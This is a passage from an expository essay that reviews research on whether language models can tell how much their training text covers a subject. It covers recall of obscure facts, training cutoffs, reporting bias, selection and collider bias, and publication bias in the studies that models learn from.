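That explanation no longer fits the best models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. A model might be able to say that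 Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first gig there.

The results for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, were as follows.

| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

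The model had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones but had much more trouble recalling the obscure ones. Reasoning before answering closed part of the gap. Smaller models still fail to store many facts. Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Page views only approximate how often a subject appears in the training text. Anything with a Wikipedia article is also fairly prominent, so models probably store facts about a small company's abandoned trial less reliably.

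These results suggest that a model may have stored a report of a failed trial even if it cannot recall it. Failure to recall such a report is therefore weak evidence that the training text contained none, especially for obscure subjects, where the evidence is weakest.

### Confidence follows familiar answers

If a model could detect how little of its training data covered a subject, it should be less confident about obscure subjects. Confidence does vary with familiarity, but it depends partly on how familiar the model's answer is, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed certain films, who performed certain songs and where certain basketball players were born. They measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the answer. They could not see the training data, so they estimated an answer's popularity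 from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its association with the subject of the question from the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

For films and songs, every model was more confident in wrong answers that were more strongly associated with the subject of the question. After controlling for the other measures, the rank correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. For example, a model might confidently name a film's producer as its director because the producer's name often appears with the film's. The pattern disappeared for basketball players, whose names rarely share an article with any city. For these questions, GPT-3.5 often answered with famous places. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, and the typical wrong city was far better known than the right one. But popularity does not explain every mistake, since the typical wrong film director was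 less well known than the right one.

Ni and colleagues then tried to use popularity to predict which answers were correct. With a suitable cut-off, token probabilities alone correctly classified 77.1% of the answers as right or wrong. Adding popularity figures from Wikipedia raised this to 83.7%, while adding the models' own estimates of popularity instead raised it to 79.0%. The models' estimates were therefore somewhat useful, but they improved accuracy by less than a third as much as the Wikipedia figures did. All six models were small or old by current standards, and the study was correlational, so it cannot show that popularity caused the models' confidence.

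More text does not always help either. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) gave models short Arabic texts and asked them to pick out the name of a place, person, food or drink. They compared accuracy with how often each name appeared in a large web corpus. Models did best on names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. Accuracy was lower for some kinds of name that appeared fewer than ten times, but it also fell for names that appeared more than a million times.

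Many of the most frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube* is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped", so most of its occurrences may have nothing to do with food. Persian and Urdu use the same script and add occurrences with other meanings. The drop was much smaller when Naous and Xu used English translations of the same texts. For Arab place names, Llama 3.3 70B was right 80.7% of the time in Arabic and 98.6% in English.

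The task was to find a name in a given text, which is easier than recalling facts about what the name refers to. Still, the result shows why counting how often a name occurs is a poor way to measure what a model knows about its subject. If a village shares its name with a common word, the training data could contain that word a million times and very little about the village.

### Signals inside the network

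A model computes token probabilities in its last step, and earlier steps may contain better information about what it knows. Researchers look for this information with probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. They train a probe to distinguish questions the model usually gets right from questions it usually gets wrong, and then test it on new questions.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, argue that a model's internal activity, or "hidden states", also reflects irrelevant things such as prompt length, so they use gradients instead. When a network trains on a text, the gradient gives the direction in which each weight should change to make that text more predictable. GRADE calculates the gradient without changing the weights. One version needs only the question and uses the model's uncertainty about what comes next. Another treats the model's own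 answer as if it were training text.

In each layer of the network, the method measures how many independent directions the change would spread over. In the question-only version this effective number is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / λ₁,

where the λs are the strengths of the separate directions, from largest to smallest. A change in a single direction scores 1, and a change spread evenly over ten scores 10. GRADE divides this by the same measure for the hidden states, to cancel the effect of long prompts, and passes the ratios from all the layers to a probe.

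Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six sets of questions. When asked directly whether it could answer questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 52.3% of the time. A probe on its hidden states was right 77.1% of the time, and the question-only version of GRADE 83.0%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the hidden-state probe was more accurate than GRADE for all three models, although the probe was little better than chance at ranking the questions.

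So small models, at least, contain information about their own limits that their answers do not reflect. But that information is about whether the model will be right, which depends on more than how much it has read. Two of the six sets consist of mathematics problems, which a model can get wrong by reasoning badly. A probe also has the same weakness as held-out tests. If the answers used to train it came from published drug trials, it would show no gap where the published record is misleading.

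### Training cutoffs as a test case

Time offers a cleaner test than obscurity, because developers know when they stopped collecting text. That date is the model's training cutoff.

Training data contains less about events shortly before its cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose an event leads to 20 web pages in its first month and 10 in each of the next eleven, for a total of 130 in the first year. If the developer stops collecting one month after the event, the corpus can contain at most 20 of those pages, or about 15%. The missing pages would also differ from the early ones. Early pages about a drug trial lean towards press releases, while reanalyses and corrections take longer to appear. A developer would therefore have good reason to publish both the date the training data ends and an earlier date up to which the model is reliable.

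Old copies add to the problem. *Dated Data*, a 2024 paper by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, measured how predictable successive versions of the same documents were to a model. The date after which the text became less predictable gave the model's "effective cutoff". *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that this date was often much earlier than the official cutoff. A new crawl picks up many outdated pages, and removing near-copies affects which version of a page survives. The effective cutoff can also differ from one subject to another.

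In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for training cutoffs by testing what models know. They had a language model draft questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025, then checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. The questions were about unpredictable events, and the researchers told the tested models to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. They then used a statistical procedure to search for dates at which the scores dropped.

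| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Drops in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

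All four models named a knowledge cutoff that was too early, by almost three years in the case of GPT-OSS-120B. At least in 2025, then, asking a model for its cutoff was not a good way to find it. One likely reason is that much of the training text about language models and their cutoffs describes earlier models.

The models' refusals were more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, 47% of those between its two drops and 95% of the later ones. It declined more often where it knew less, even well before its official cutoff. Other models' refusals matched their knowledge poorly. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions after its drop, and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%, so both answered most of the questions about events they had not read about.

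Eleven models from nine companies had their first drop within the same eight days of February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early drop could mark the boundary between two phases of training, but so many separate training schedules are unlikely to coincide that closely. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the news pages that the companies' crawlers could reach, seems a more natural explanation. If the questions changed, the scores for the middle period are weaker evidence about coverage than they appear.

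### The year a model implies and the year it states

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a way to date a model without asking it for a date. They gave it the words "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the year the model implicitly treats as the present.

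On 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned further, the year implied by verb tense differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. The predictability method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years, though the comparison is a little unfair because that method measures something else. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose data ends in December 2023, the predictability method gave September 2018. This is a poor estimate of when the data ends, but it may be a reasonable one of how old most of the text is. The verb-tense method estimates when the data ends but provides little information about how much the data thins out before then.

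The implied year probably comes directly from word frequencies. In a sample of OLMo 2's data, van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed the phrase "In [year] there". The counts gave 2020 for the first stage of pretraining and 2024 for the second. The smaller OLMo 2 model's implied year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second.

The year that a model states has a different source. When the researchers asked the base versions of OLMo 2 for the current year, the answers varied with the wording of the prompt and averaged between 2011 and 2016. The year mentioned most often in the pretraining data was 2008 in one stage and 2010 in the other. The models consistently stated 2023 only after fine-tuning on example conversations, where 2023 was the most common year. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations, the model stated 2223 but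 still used verb tenses as if it were 2022.

Stating the current year in a prompt similarly affected the year a model gave more than its verb tenses. The researchers told a version of the smaller OLMo 2 model, fine-tuned with such prompts, that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250. It stated exactly that year in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verb tenses matched the year in only 1.7%. Larger models did not reliably fix this. The best of the others, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the year it was given, and its tenses matched that year in 53.3% of cases.

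A model's token probabilities can thus contain accurate information about its training data, while its statements depend on later tuning and on the prompt. If the same holds for coverage in general, a model's stated confidence may not reflect the information in its probabilities.

### Where stated confidence comes from

When a model says it is 90% sure, the number is generated text. Some numbers are much more common in text than others, and people prefer round ones. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found that "100%" is especially frequent in newspapers, often in quotations from people who are certain of something, while "50%" is more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

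Ulmer and colleagues compared these frequencies with the percentages that six commercial models gave when answering exam questions. The rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For words such as "probably" and "certainly", they ranged from 0.33 to 0.53. The researchers could not check whether their texts were in the models' training data. The correlation does not make stated confidence useless, since rounding 72% to 70% changes the estimate very little.

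In another, more worrying experiment, they put the same 250 trivia questions to the models in different invented situations, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In strict hierarchies the models almost always expressed certainty or doubt, which they often left out in a neutral setting. The accuracy of their stated confidence levels also varied widely between situations, with calibration errors of up to 44 percentage points. The models had read the same amount about each question in every situation, so that amount cannot explain the difference.

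Later tuning has mixed effects. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2024 study of reward models, which score a model's answers during tuning according to human preferences. The reward models gave hedged statements negative scores, which would train a model to express less uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which this kind of tuning made token probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence percentages that models stated.

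All this evidence comes from models that are now well behind the best. Recent tests by Shao and colleagues showed that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol can state almost exact probabilities when the prompt supplies the necessary figures, so the numbers such models give are not just repeated from common phrases. A question about an obscure drug doesn't supply such figures, so the model would have to estimate for itself how much it had read about the drug. Researchers could test this ability directly with an open model such as Olmo 3, by counting the relevant documents in its training data and checking whether stated confidence rises with the count when accuracy is held fixed.

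### Knowing that little was read and knowing why

Suppose a model detects that its training data included only three reports about trials of a certain type of drug, all of them positive. There may have been only three trials, or there may have been thirty, most of them too recent to have been written up, or reported only in Slovak and removed by a filter that kept only English. The sponsors may also have withheld the failures. The model would be equally unfamiliar with the subject in each case.

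The right conclusion depends a good deal on how the reports were selected. A reader who considers every success rate equally likely starts with a best estimate of 50%. If publication did not depend on the results, three positive reports raise the estimate to 80%. If publication multiplied the odds of success by 41, as in world B, they raise it only to 56%, because the reader would expect to see positive reports almost regardless of how well the drugs work. Readers who sense that they have read little have reason to be unsure of either estimate, but that sense does not help them choose between the two.

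A model can more easily explain thin coverage when the subject is recent. If it knows its training cutoff, it can work out that most reports on trials from the month before had not yet been published. It has no similar clue for telling a subject that nobody studied from one whose results a company never published.

Familiarity with a subject does not help a model account for selection when the selected evidence is plentiful. If a model were trained on 10,000 published reports from world B, any internal signal of familiarity would be strong and would accurately reflect how much the model had read. A model that based its confidence on that signal would be confident in the published success rate, which is five times the true one.

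## Whether models separate what is often written from what often happens

Plentiful text can mislead even about everyday life, because people write about some events far more than others. Gordon and Van Durme showed this in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using word counts from about a trillion words of web text that Google gathered around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

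For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official figures for the United States in 2006.

| | Crashes | Mentions of such crashes in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The last column is approximate, since web pages also discuss crashes in other years and countries. Still, the official figures record 52,000 car crashes for each plane crash, while someone who judged by the text alone would think there were about three.

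Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for such gaps. First, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what everyone knows. People mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg, but rarely a yellow pencil or a man with two. Second, people prefer to write about what interests them. In both cases, an event's chance of being written about depends on the event itself, so the unwritten events are missing not at random.

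Common knowledge does leave traces in other sentences, though, unlike a trial that nobody wrote up. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. A good enough reader could learn what is normal from text that rarely states it.

### Small models exaggerated and large ones improved

Early language models did not separate what is often written from what often happens. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used American statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things over a lifetime. They then had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 fill in sentences such as "The person is ___".

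The models' scores were further from the real frequencies than word counts were. On a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match, the counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77. The models did better than the counts on some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. BERT overestimated how often people die, perhaps because it trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which trained on web pages, overestimated murders and arrests.

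However, filling in a sentence is a different task from estimating a frequency. Hardly anyone writes "The person is breathing" unless it was in doubt, so a model that predicts text well should rarely produce that sentence. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues more generally that token probabilities reflect how often events happen only if the model learned from unbiased language.

Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models could use indirect evidence of ordinary facts, such as remarks about surprising exceptions. The models had to choose the likelier cause or effect of an event, and the researchers added sentences of the "yet, surprisingly" kind to help them. Four of the five models did worse with these sentences. The models associated onions with watering eyes but were largely insensitive to negation. For example, they wrongly rated as plausible a sentence about a cook who ran out of onions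 "yet, for some reason" did not have watering eyes.

Colours became the standard test of reporting bias. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours. For objects with one typical colour, the colour mentioned most often in the books was correct only 43.9% of the time. The best text-only model scored 42.9%, and the models' answers were closer to the colour frequencies in the text than to people's ratings.

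A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to much larger models. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model named the right colour for 82.3% of the single-colour objects, compared with 80.8% for Google's largest PaLM model and 19.7% for the smallest GPT-3 model. Unlike the smaller models' answers, the largest models' answers also correlated more with human judgement than with the text counts.

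"Green banana" is still the more common phrase in the books, so the large models must have learned the right colour from something other than adjacent words. Liu and colleagues suggest that they might use longer passages, or might have learned what "most" means in a prompt about the colour of most bananas. Without examples in the prompt, PaLM scored only 53.0%, so it had probably learned many colours that it gave only when examples showed what kind of answer was wanted. A model's default continuation can therefore reproduce reporting bias even when the model has the information to correct it.

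Typical colours are an easy case because people agree on them, but unusual events are harder. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models could tell possible events from impossible ones when the possible events were typical or when related words pointed to the answer, but became unreliable without those clues. The tests were small, with 154 pairs of sentences for each English task and 57 for each Mandarin one. The results suggest that some earlier successes came from recognising familiar combinations of words, and reporting bias distorts which combinations are familiar.

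### What picture captions leave out

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, and their captions have gaps of their own. Someone who posts a photograph of a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people standing behind the field. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used theories of conversation to predict four things that captions would omit:

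- where objects are in relation to each other
- how many there are
- what is absent from the picture
- what happened before or will happen after

They searched for suitable keywords in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web captions. They then read 100 matches of each kind to see how many really described such things, since a phrase like "right of way" doesn't describe position. All four were rare, each less common than the word "black", which appears in 3.2% of the captions.

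The researchers then had models choose the right caption for a picture, though for counting, some models gave a number instead. OpenCLIP models, trained only on LAION, did badly. Molmo is an open model whose developers asked people to describe counts and positions. OpenAI released o1 in 2024.

| | Position | Counting | Absence | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LAION-2B captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
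| Score of a small OpenCLIP model | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| Same model type, with translated captions | 27.4% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 51.5% |
| Score of a larger OpenCLIP model | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

People get essentially all of these questions right. OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on questions about absence because it tended to ignore the word "not" and choose a caption naming something that was in the image.

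Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion captions. Larger models and more data did not improve results on position or the order of events. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing. The error on absence stayed near 87%. More data of the same kind left the bias in place, as in the Facebook vaccine survey.

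Captions translated from other languages did not help either, apart from a small gain on absence. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out the same things, but one comparison is weak evidence for so broad a claim. The large drop in counting may instead have occurred because the counting pictures came from LAION, which could have given an advantage to the model trained on LAION's English captions.

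Asking for the missing information worked better. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions from COCO, an older caption dataset, 2 captions in 100 mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned something happening before or after something else. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, 52 mentioned something absent and 44 mentioned before or after. Asking for one kind did not produce the others, and requiring longer captions was not enough to produce them either.

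The benefit for a trained model is less certain. When the researchers further trained the model LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. They could not afford to build a full training set with the new instructions.

These results seem to contradict the finding on colours, where scale did help. Kamath and colleagues point out that colours combine predictably. Black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, so a model that sees pictures can recognise a yellow banana even if captions seldom mention one. But "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so examples of one teach a model little about the other. The paper's title is also stronger than the tests can support for current systems. Models such as o1 did well on everything except absence, and because their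 makers do not publish the training data, outsiders cannot tell how much of this came from scale and how much from data collected to fill the gaps.

### Estimates of real populations

Tests that use colours and captions check whether a model knows what is normal. Researchers can also ask a model for a base rate, such as the share of 45-year-old women who have diabetes, and compare its number with official statistics.

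Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested models against ten American datasets on subjects including health, drug use, work, household finances, political views and arrests. Most of the datasets are weighted to represent the whole country. In one of their two methods, they asked a model a question such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and either measured the probability of "yes" or asked repeatedly and counted the answers. They then compared the result with the real share. The models did poorly overall, and Plečko and colleagues conclude that models do not naturally absorb statistics about the real world from text.

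However, yes-or-no answers may not show whether a model has misjudged how common something is. Suppose 20% of people in some group have used the drug. The best single answer about any person in that group is then "no", and a model that always gives it may still have judged the share correctly. *Express Your Doubts* warns that when a prompt asks a question, the probabilities reflect which reply would be best, and generally not how often the event occurs.

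Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, avoided the problem by asking models to state a probability distribution for a number. They took 178 averages and rates from a national health survey, a set of job advertisements and a database of companies. Most involved random combinations of conditions, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few such figures are likely to appear in training text, so a model has to work them out from related knowledge.

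Overall, the models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates from five random cases. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than one from a small random sample.

| | Closer than 5 random cases | Closer than 30 random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% |
| Companies | 51% | 51% |
| Pay | 37% | 9% |

Models do best on health, perhaps partly because people write so much about it, but the comparison also depends on how much the cases vary. Salaries for similar jobs are fairly close together, so a few of them give a good estimate. Company funding varies so much that even thirty companies can give a bad estimate, which probably explains why o4-mini did no worse against the larger sample.

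More important for this question, the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a wide distribution was not a reliable sign that an estimate was far off.

The ranges that models give are also too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for rough numerical estimates, each with an interval that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. On average the intervals contained it 65% of the time, so they missed it 35 times as often as they should have. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they ignored the extremes of the range of values they consider possible.

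They corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which adjusts them according to the errors on questions with known answers. The adjusted intervals contained the correct answer 99% of the time. The method guarantees this coverage for new questions of the same kind as those used for the adjustment. If the known answers are mainly about well-documented subjects, the adjusted intervals could still be too narrow for subjects that few people write about.

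All these models date from 2025 or before, and the best current ones may estimate better.

### Whether the errors follow coverage

Models could estimate base rates badly without being biased towards what newspapers cover. To tell the difference, a researcher could ask models for the yearly number of deaths from many causes, then check whether they overestimate the causes that get the most coverage. The researcher should compare causes that kill similar numbers of people, because an unsure estimator tends to guess too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. That could look like an effect of the news if the rare causes are also the dramatic ones. The test should also include figures that nobody has published, as Renda and colleagues did, because a model can recall a well-known total without correcting for uneven coverage.

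The early results from Shwartz and Choi suggest that coverage has an effect, since RoBERTa exaggerated the frequency of murders and arrests in particular. But they tested sentence completions from small models, and larger models' success on colours shows that such a bias can shrink.

Selective coverage can distort several quantities at once. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding by Eisensee and Strömberg that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. Suppose, for simplicity, that newspapers report every disaster that kills at least 10 people in Eastern Europe or at least 400 in Africa, and no others. A reader would see too few African disasters and think the typical one was far deadlier than it is. Region and death toll would also be correlated in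 the newspapers, even if disasters were equally deadly in both regions.

### How selection creates correlations

This is the same mechanism as in the hospital example, where two unrelated diseases seemed to exclude each other among patients. When being in the data depends on two things, they become related within the data even if they are unrelated outside it. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, because two arrows meet at it in a causal graph.

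McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, applies the idea to gender and dates. In a simplified form, the graph is

date of birth → included in the corpus ← gender.

No arrow connects date and gender, since about half of all babies are girls in any year. But whether someone has a Wikipedia article depends on both, because women in earlier periods had less access to the positions that made people famous. (McMilin's full graph has "access to resources" as a step between the two causes and inclusion.) Suppose Wikipedia has articles on 90 men and 10 women born in 1801, and on 60 men and 40 women born in 1981. The probability that a person with an article is a woman is then 10% for those born in 1801 and 40% for those born in 1981, while in the general population it is about half for both years.

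A human reader knows both Wikipedia and the world and can distinguish between them. Gordon and Van Durme describe how Cyc, a hand-built database of general knowledge, failed to make this kind of distinction. It once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had on record from that time was.

McMilin tested whether language models make a similar mistake by giving BERT and RoBERTa sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and measuring the probabilities of male and female pronouns. Each year or country appeared in 60 sentences, with different verb tenses and stages of life. The years ranged from 1801 to 2001, and the countries were the ten highest and ten lowest in the World Economic Forum's ranking of gender equality. Female pronouns became more likely in later years and in higher-ranked countries, as the graph predicts.

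McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, extended the test to models up to GPT-4 Turbo and found the effect in a wide range of them. Its strength depended little on model size, even across a thousandfold difference, and more on tuning after pretraining. BART and UL2, two model families with more varied pretraining tasks, showed the smallest effects.

The experiments show the correlation but cannot prove that selection caused it. Older English texts often use "he" for a person of unknown sex, which would also make male pronouns more likely next to early dates. This usage explains the correlation with countries less well, since all the test sentences were in English.

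### Using a false correlation as a warning

McMilin cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that the true probabilities cannot be recovered from data selected in this way without outside information or assumptions. This is the identification problem again. McMilin used the correlation, rather than trying to remove it, to detect when a model has no good basis for an answer.

The method puts an early date in front of a sentence, then a late one, and checks whether the model's probability of a female pronoun changes. If the sentence makes the person's gender clear, the date should not affect the pronoun. When the gender is unclear, the model may rely on whatever weak associations it has, including the false one between dates and gender.

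For example, in "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the missing pronoun refers to the man, and changing the date moved RoBERTa's probability by only 0.1 percentage points. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", the pronoun refers to the doctor, whose gender is unknown, and the probability moved by 14 percentage points, even though the sentence contains the word "man".

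McMilin treated any shift of more than half a point as a sign that the sentence left the gender open. The table gives the accuracy of this rule, averaged over sentences that settle the gender and sentences that don't, so guessing would score 50%. The simplified sentences mention only one person.

| | Original sentences | Simplified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, tuned on examples | 85% | 96% |
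| GPT-4 | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 70% | 86% |

The rule never raised a false alarm with GPT-4, but it flagged only 24% of the original sentences that left the gender open. McMilin suggests that newer models may have been trained on the well-known test sentences, which would weaken their response to the date. The rule also depends on the model having the false correlation, and a model could lose that correlation but still give confident answers for some other bad reason.

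Someone also has to know in advance which variable should be irrelevant. That is easy with birth years and pronouns but harder with drug trials, because the year or country of a trial might be related to whether the drug worked. A shift shows that something other than the sentence is affecting the answer, but it does not give the right probability. The correct answer of about one half comes from knowing how many girls and boys are born, which has to be learned from outside the biographies.

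### Groups and places with little coverage

Plečko and colleagues mention two studies that compare models' answers with those of survey respondents. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) used questions from the Pew Research Center to see whether models answer like particular demographic groups, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) used the American Community Survey. A model that can stand in for respondents should reproduce how much people within a group disagree as well as their average view.

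These are easy to confuse with the model's own uncertainty. Suppose that 60% of a small ethnic group supports some policy, and a researcher asks a model 100 times to answer as a member of the group. If the model always gives the most likely answer, all 100 answers will support the policy, and the group will look unanimous. Someone who measures uncertainty by how much a model's answers vary would also conclude that the model was certain, although its training data might include almost nothing written by members of the group.

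A well-calibrated model would treat the two separately. Suppose its training text includes comments on the policy from only ten members of the group, six of them in favour. Even if those ten were a random sample, the standard error of the 60% estimate would be about 15 percentage points. For a large group with 10,000 such comments, it would be about half a point. Even if both groups were equally divided, the model should give a much wider interval for the share of supporters in the small one. It should widen that interval further because people who post comments may differ from people who don't.

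The available results give little reason to expect such behaviour from 2025 models. Their intervals were generally too narrow, and their confidence was only weakly correlated with their accuracy. If the same holds across groups, their intervals will be no wider for the groups they are most often wrong about.

McMilin's pronoun tests show how selection could make a model more certain about people with little coverage. If a model accounted for how few biographies of women from a country its training data contained, it should give "he" and "she" close to even odds in a sentence with no clue to the person's gender. A model that just learns from the biographies it has will give "she" a lower probability, because few of them are about women. If that probability falls from 50% to 10%, the prediction becomes more confident even though only the choice of whom to write about has changed.

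A model can make good estimates about a country that few people write about if one of the few documents reports a count of the whole population, such as a census. The infant mortality rankings in the study by Manvi and colleagues are an example.

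## Whether models allow for unpublished results and failed firms

Few fields keep a list of the studies that researchers ran and then abandoned, so estimates of how many are missing usually combine the published record with assumptions about how it would look if every study had been published.

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) made such an estimate for political science in *It must be very hard to publish null results*. They used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the findings in the abstracts of 101,475 articles published in 156 journals between 2010 and 2024. A null result is a finding of no statistically significant effect. The table covers the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference.

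| | At least one significant result in the abstract | At least one null result | Only null results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statistical articles | 94% | 18% | 1.7% |
| Experiments | 95% | 28% | 3.1% |
| Preregistered studies | 93% | 39% | 6.3% |

To judge how odd this is, Briggs and colleagues worked out how many null results political scientists should get. They took the power of a typical test, its chance of detecting a real effect, to be 25%, an estimate from earlier work. They also assumed that 75% of the hypotheses are true, and that 5% of tests of false ones come out significant by luck. The probability of a null result is then

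1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

If a study runs five independent tests, the chance that all five give null results is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Out of 1,000 studies, 328 would find nothing significant and 672 would find something. If all 672 were published, only 12 or 13 of the other 328 (3.8%) can have appeared as null results, given how rare null-only abstracts are. Many studies with significant results also go unpublished, but the calculation is only about relative rates. On these assumptions, a study with a significant result was about 26 times as likely to be published as one without.

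Briggs and colleagues estimate that significance gives a single result a ten- to hundredfold advantage across a range of plausible assumptions. Nobody can measure the share of true hypotheses directly, so they tried other values for it and varied the number of tests. These changes do not easily remove the estimated selection. With five independent tests per study, about 55% of all tests would have to be significant for abstracts reporting only null results to be this rare without selection. Even if every hypothesis were true, reaching 55% would require more than twice the estimated power.

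The estimate covers several processes. Some researchers shelve a null result, some journals reject it, and some authors publish it but leave it out of the abstract. Other researchers try different analyses until one is significant, so the study is available but its result is misleading. A reader who corrects only for missing studies would still be too optimistic. Abstracts matter especially for language models because they are often the only part of a paywalled article that a crawler can collect.

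A different comparison gives a similar figure. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2021 study of psychology papers by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens. Of 152 standard papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The odds of a positive result were therefore about 30 times as high in the standard papers. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Still, the factor of 41 in world B, the invented example in which sponsors hide failed drug trials, is plausible.

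### Right order, wrong size

A model that did not correct for selection in this literature would predict too many effects and overestimate their size. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions against 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how such people would respond to each version of a survey, for example with and without a persuasive message, and the difference between the simulated groups was the predicted effect.

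The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people. The correlation stayed high for studies that were neither published nor posted online by the model's training cutoff, so memory does not explain it. For 606 effects from 15 megastudies (experiments that test many interventions at once), the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

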